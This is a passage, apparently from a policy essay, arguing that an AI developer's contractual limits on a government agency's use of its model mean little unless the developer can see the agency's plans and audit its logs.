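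Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was in the first situation, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and OpenAI has seven rivals on the classified networks.

If the promise is not credible, the clause makes the project look legitimate without constraining the agency. The agency can still tell legislators that a safety-minded developer agreed to the project, and the developer can use the clause to reassure its staff. The developer may have other good reasons to sign, such as believing that summarising foreign messages is worthwhile in itself, but it should not advertise the clause as a safeguard.

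Before signing, the developer should ask to see the agency's written plan for the model, since a promise not to do something the agency never intended to do constrains it little. The developer should also ask for permission to publish the clause and for its own security-cleared staff or an independent inspector to have access to the logs. If the agency refuses to let anyone outside the project see the logs, the developer should expect to learn of a breach from a newspaper, as Microsoft did, if it learns of the breach at all.
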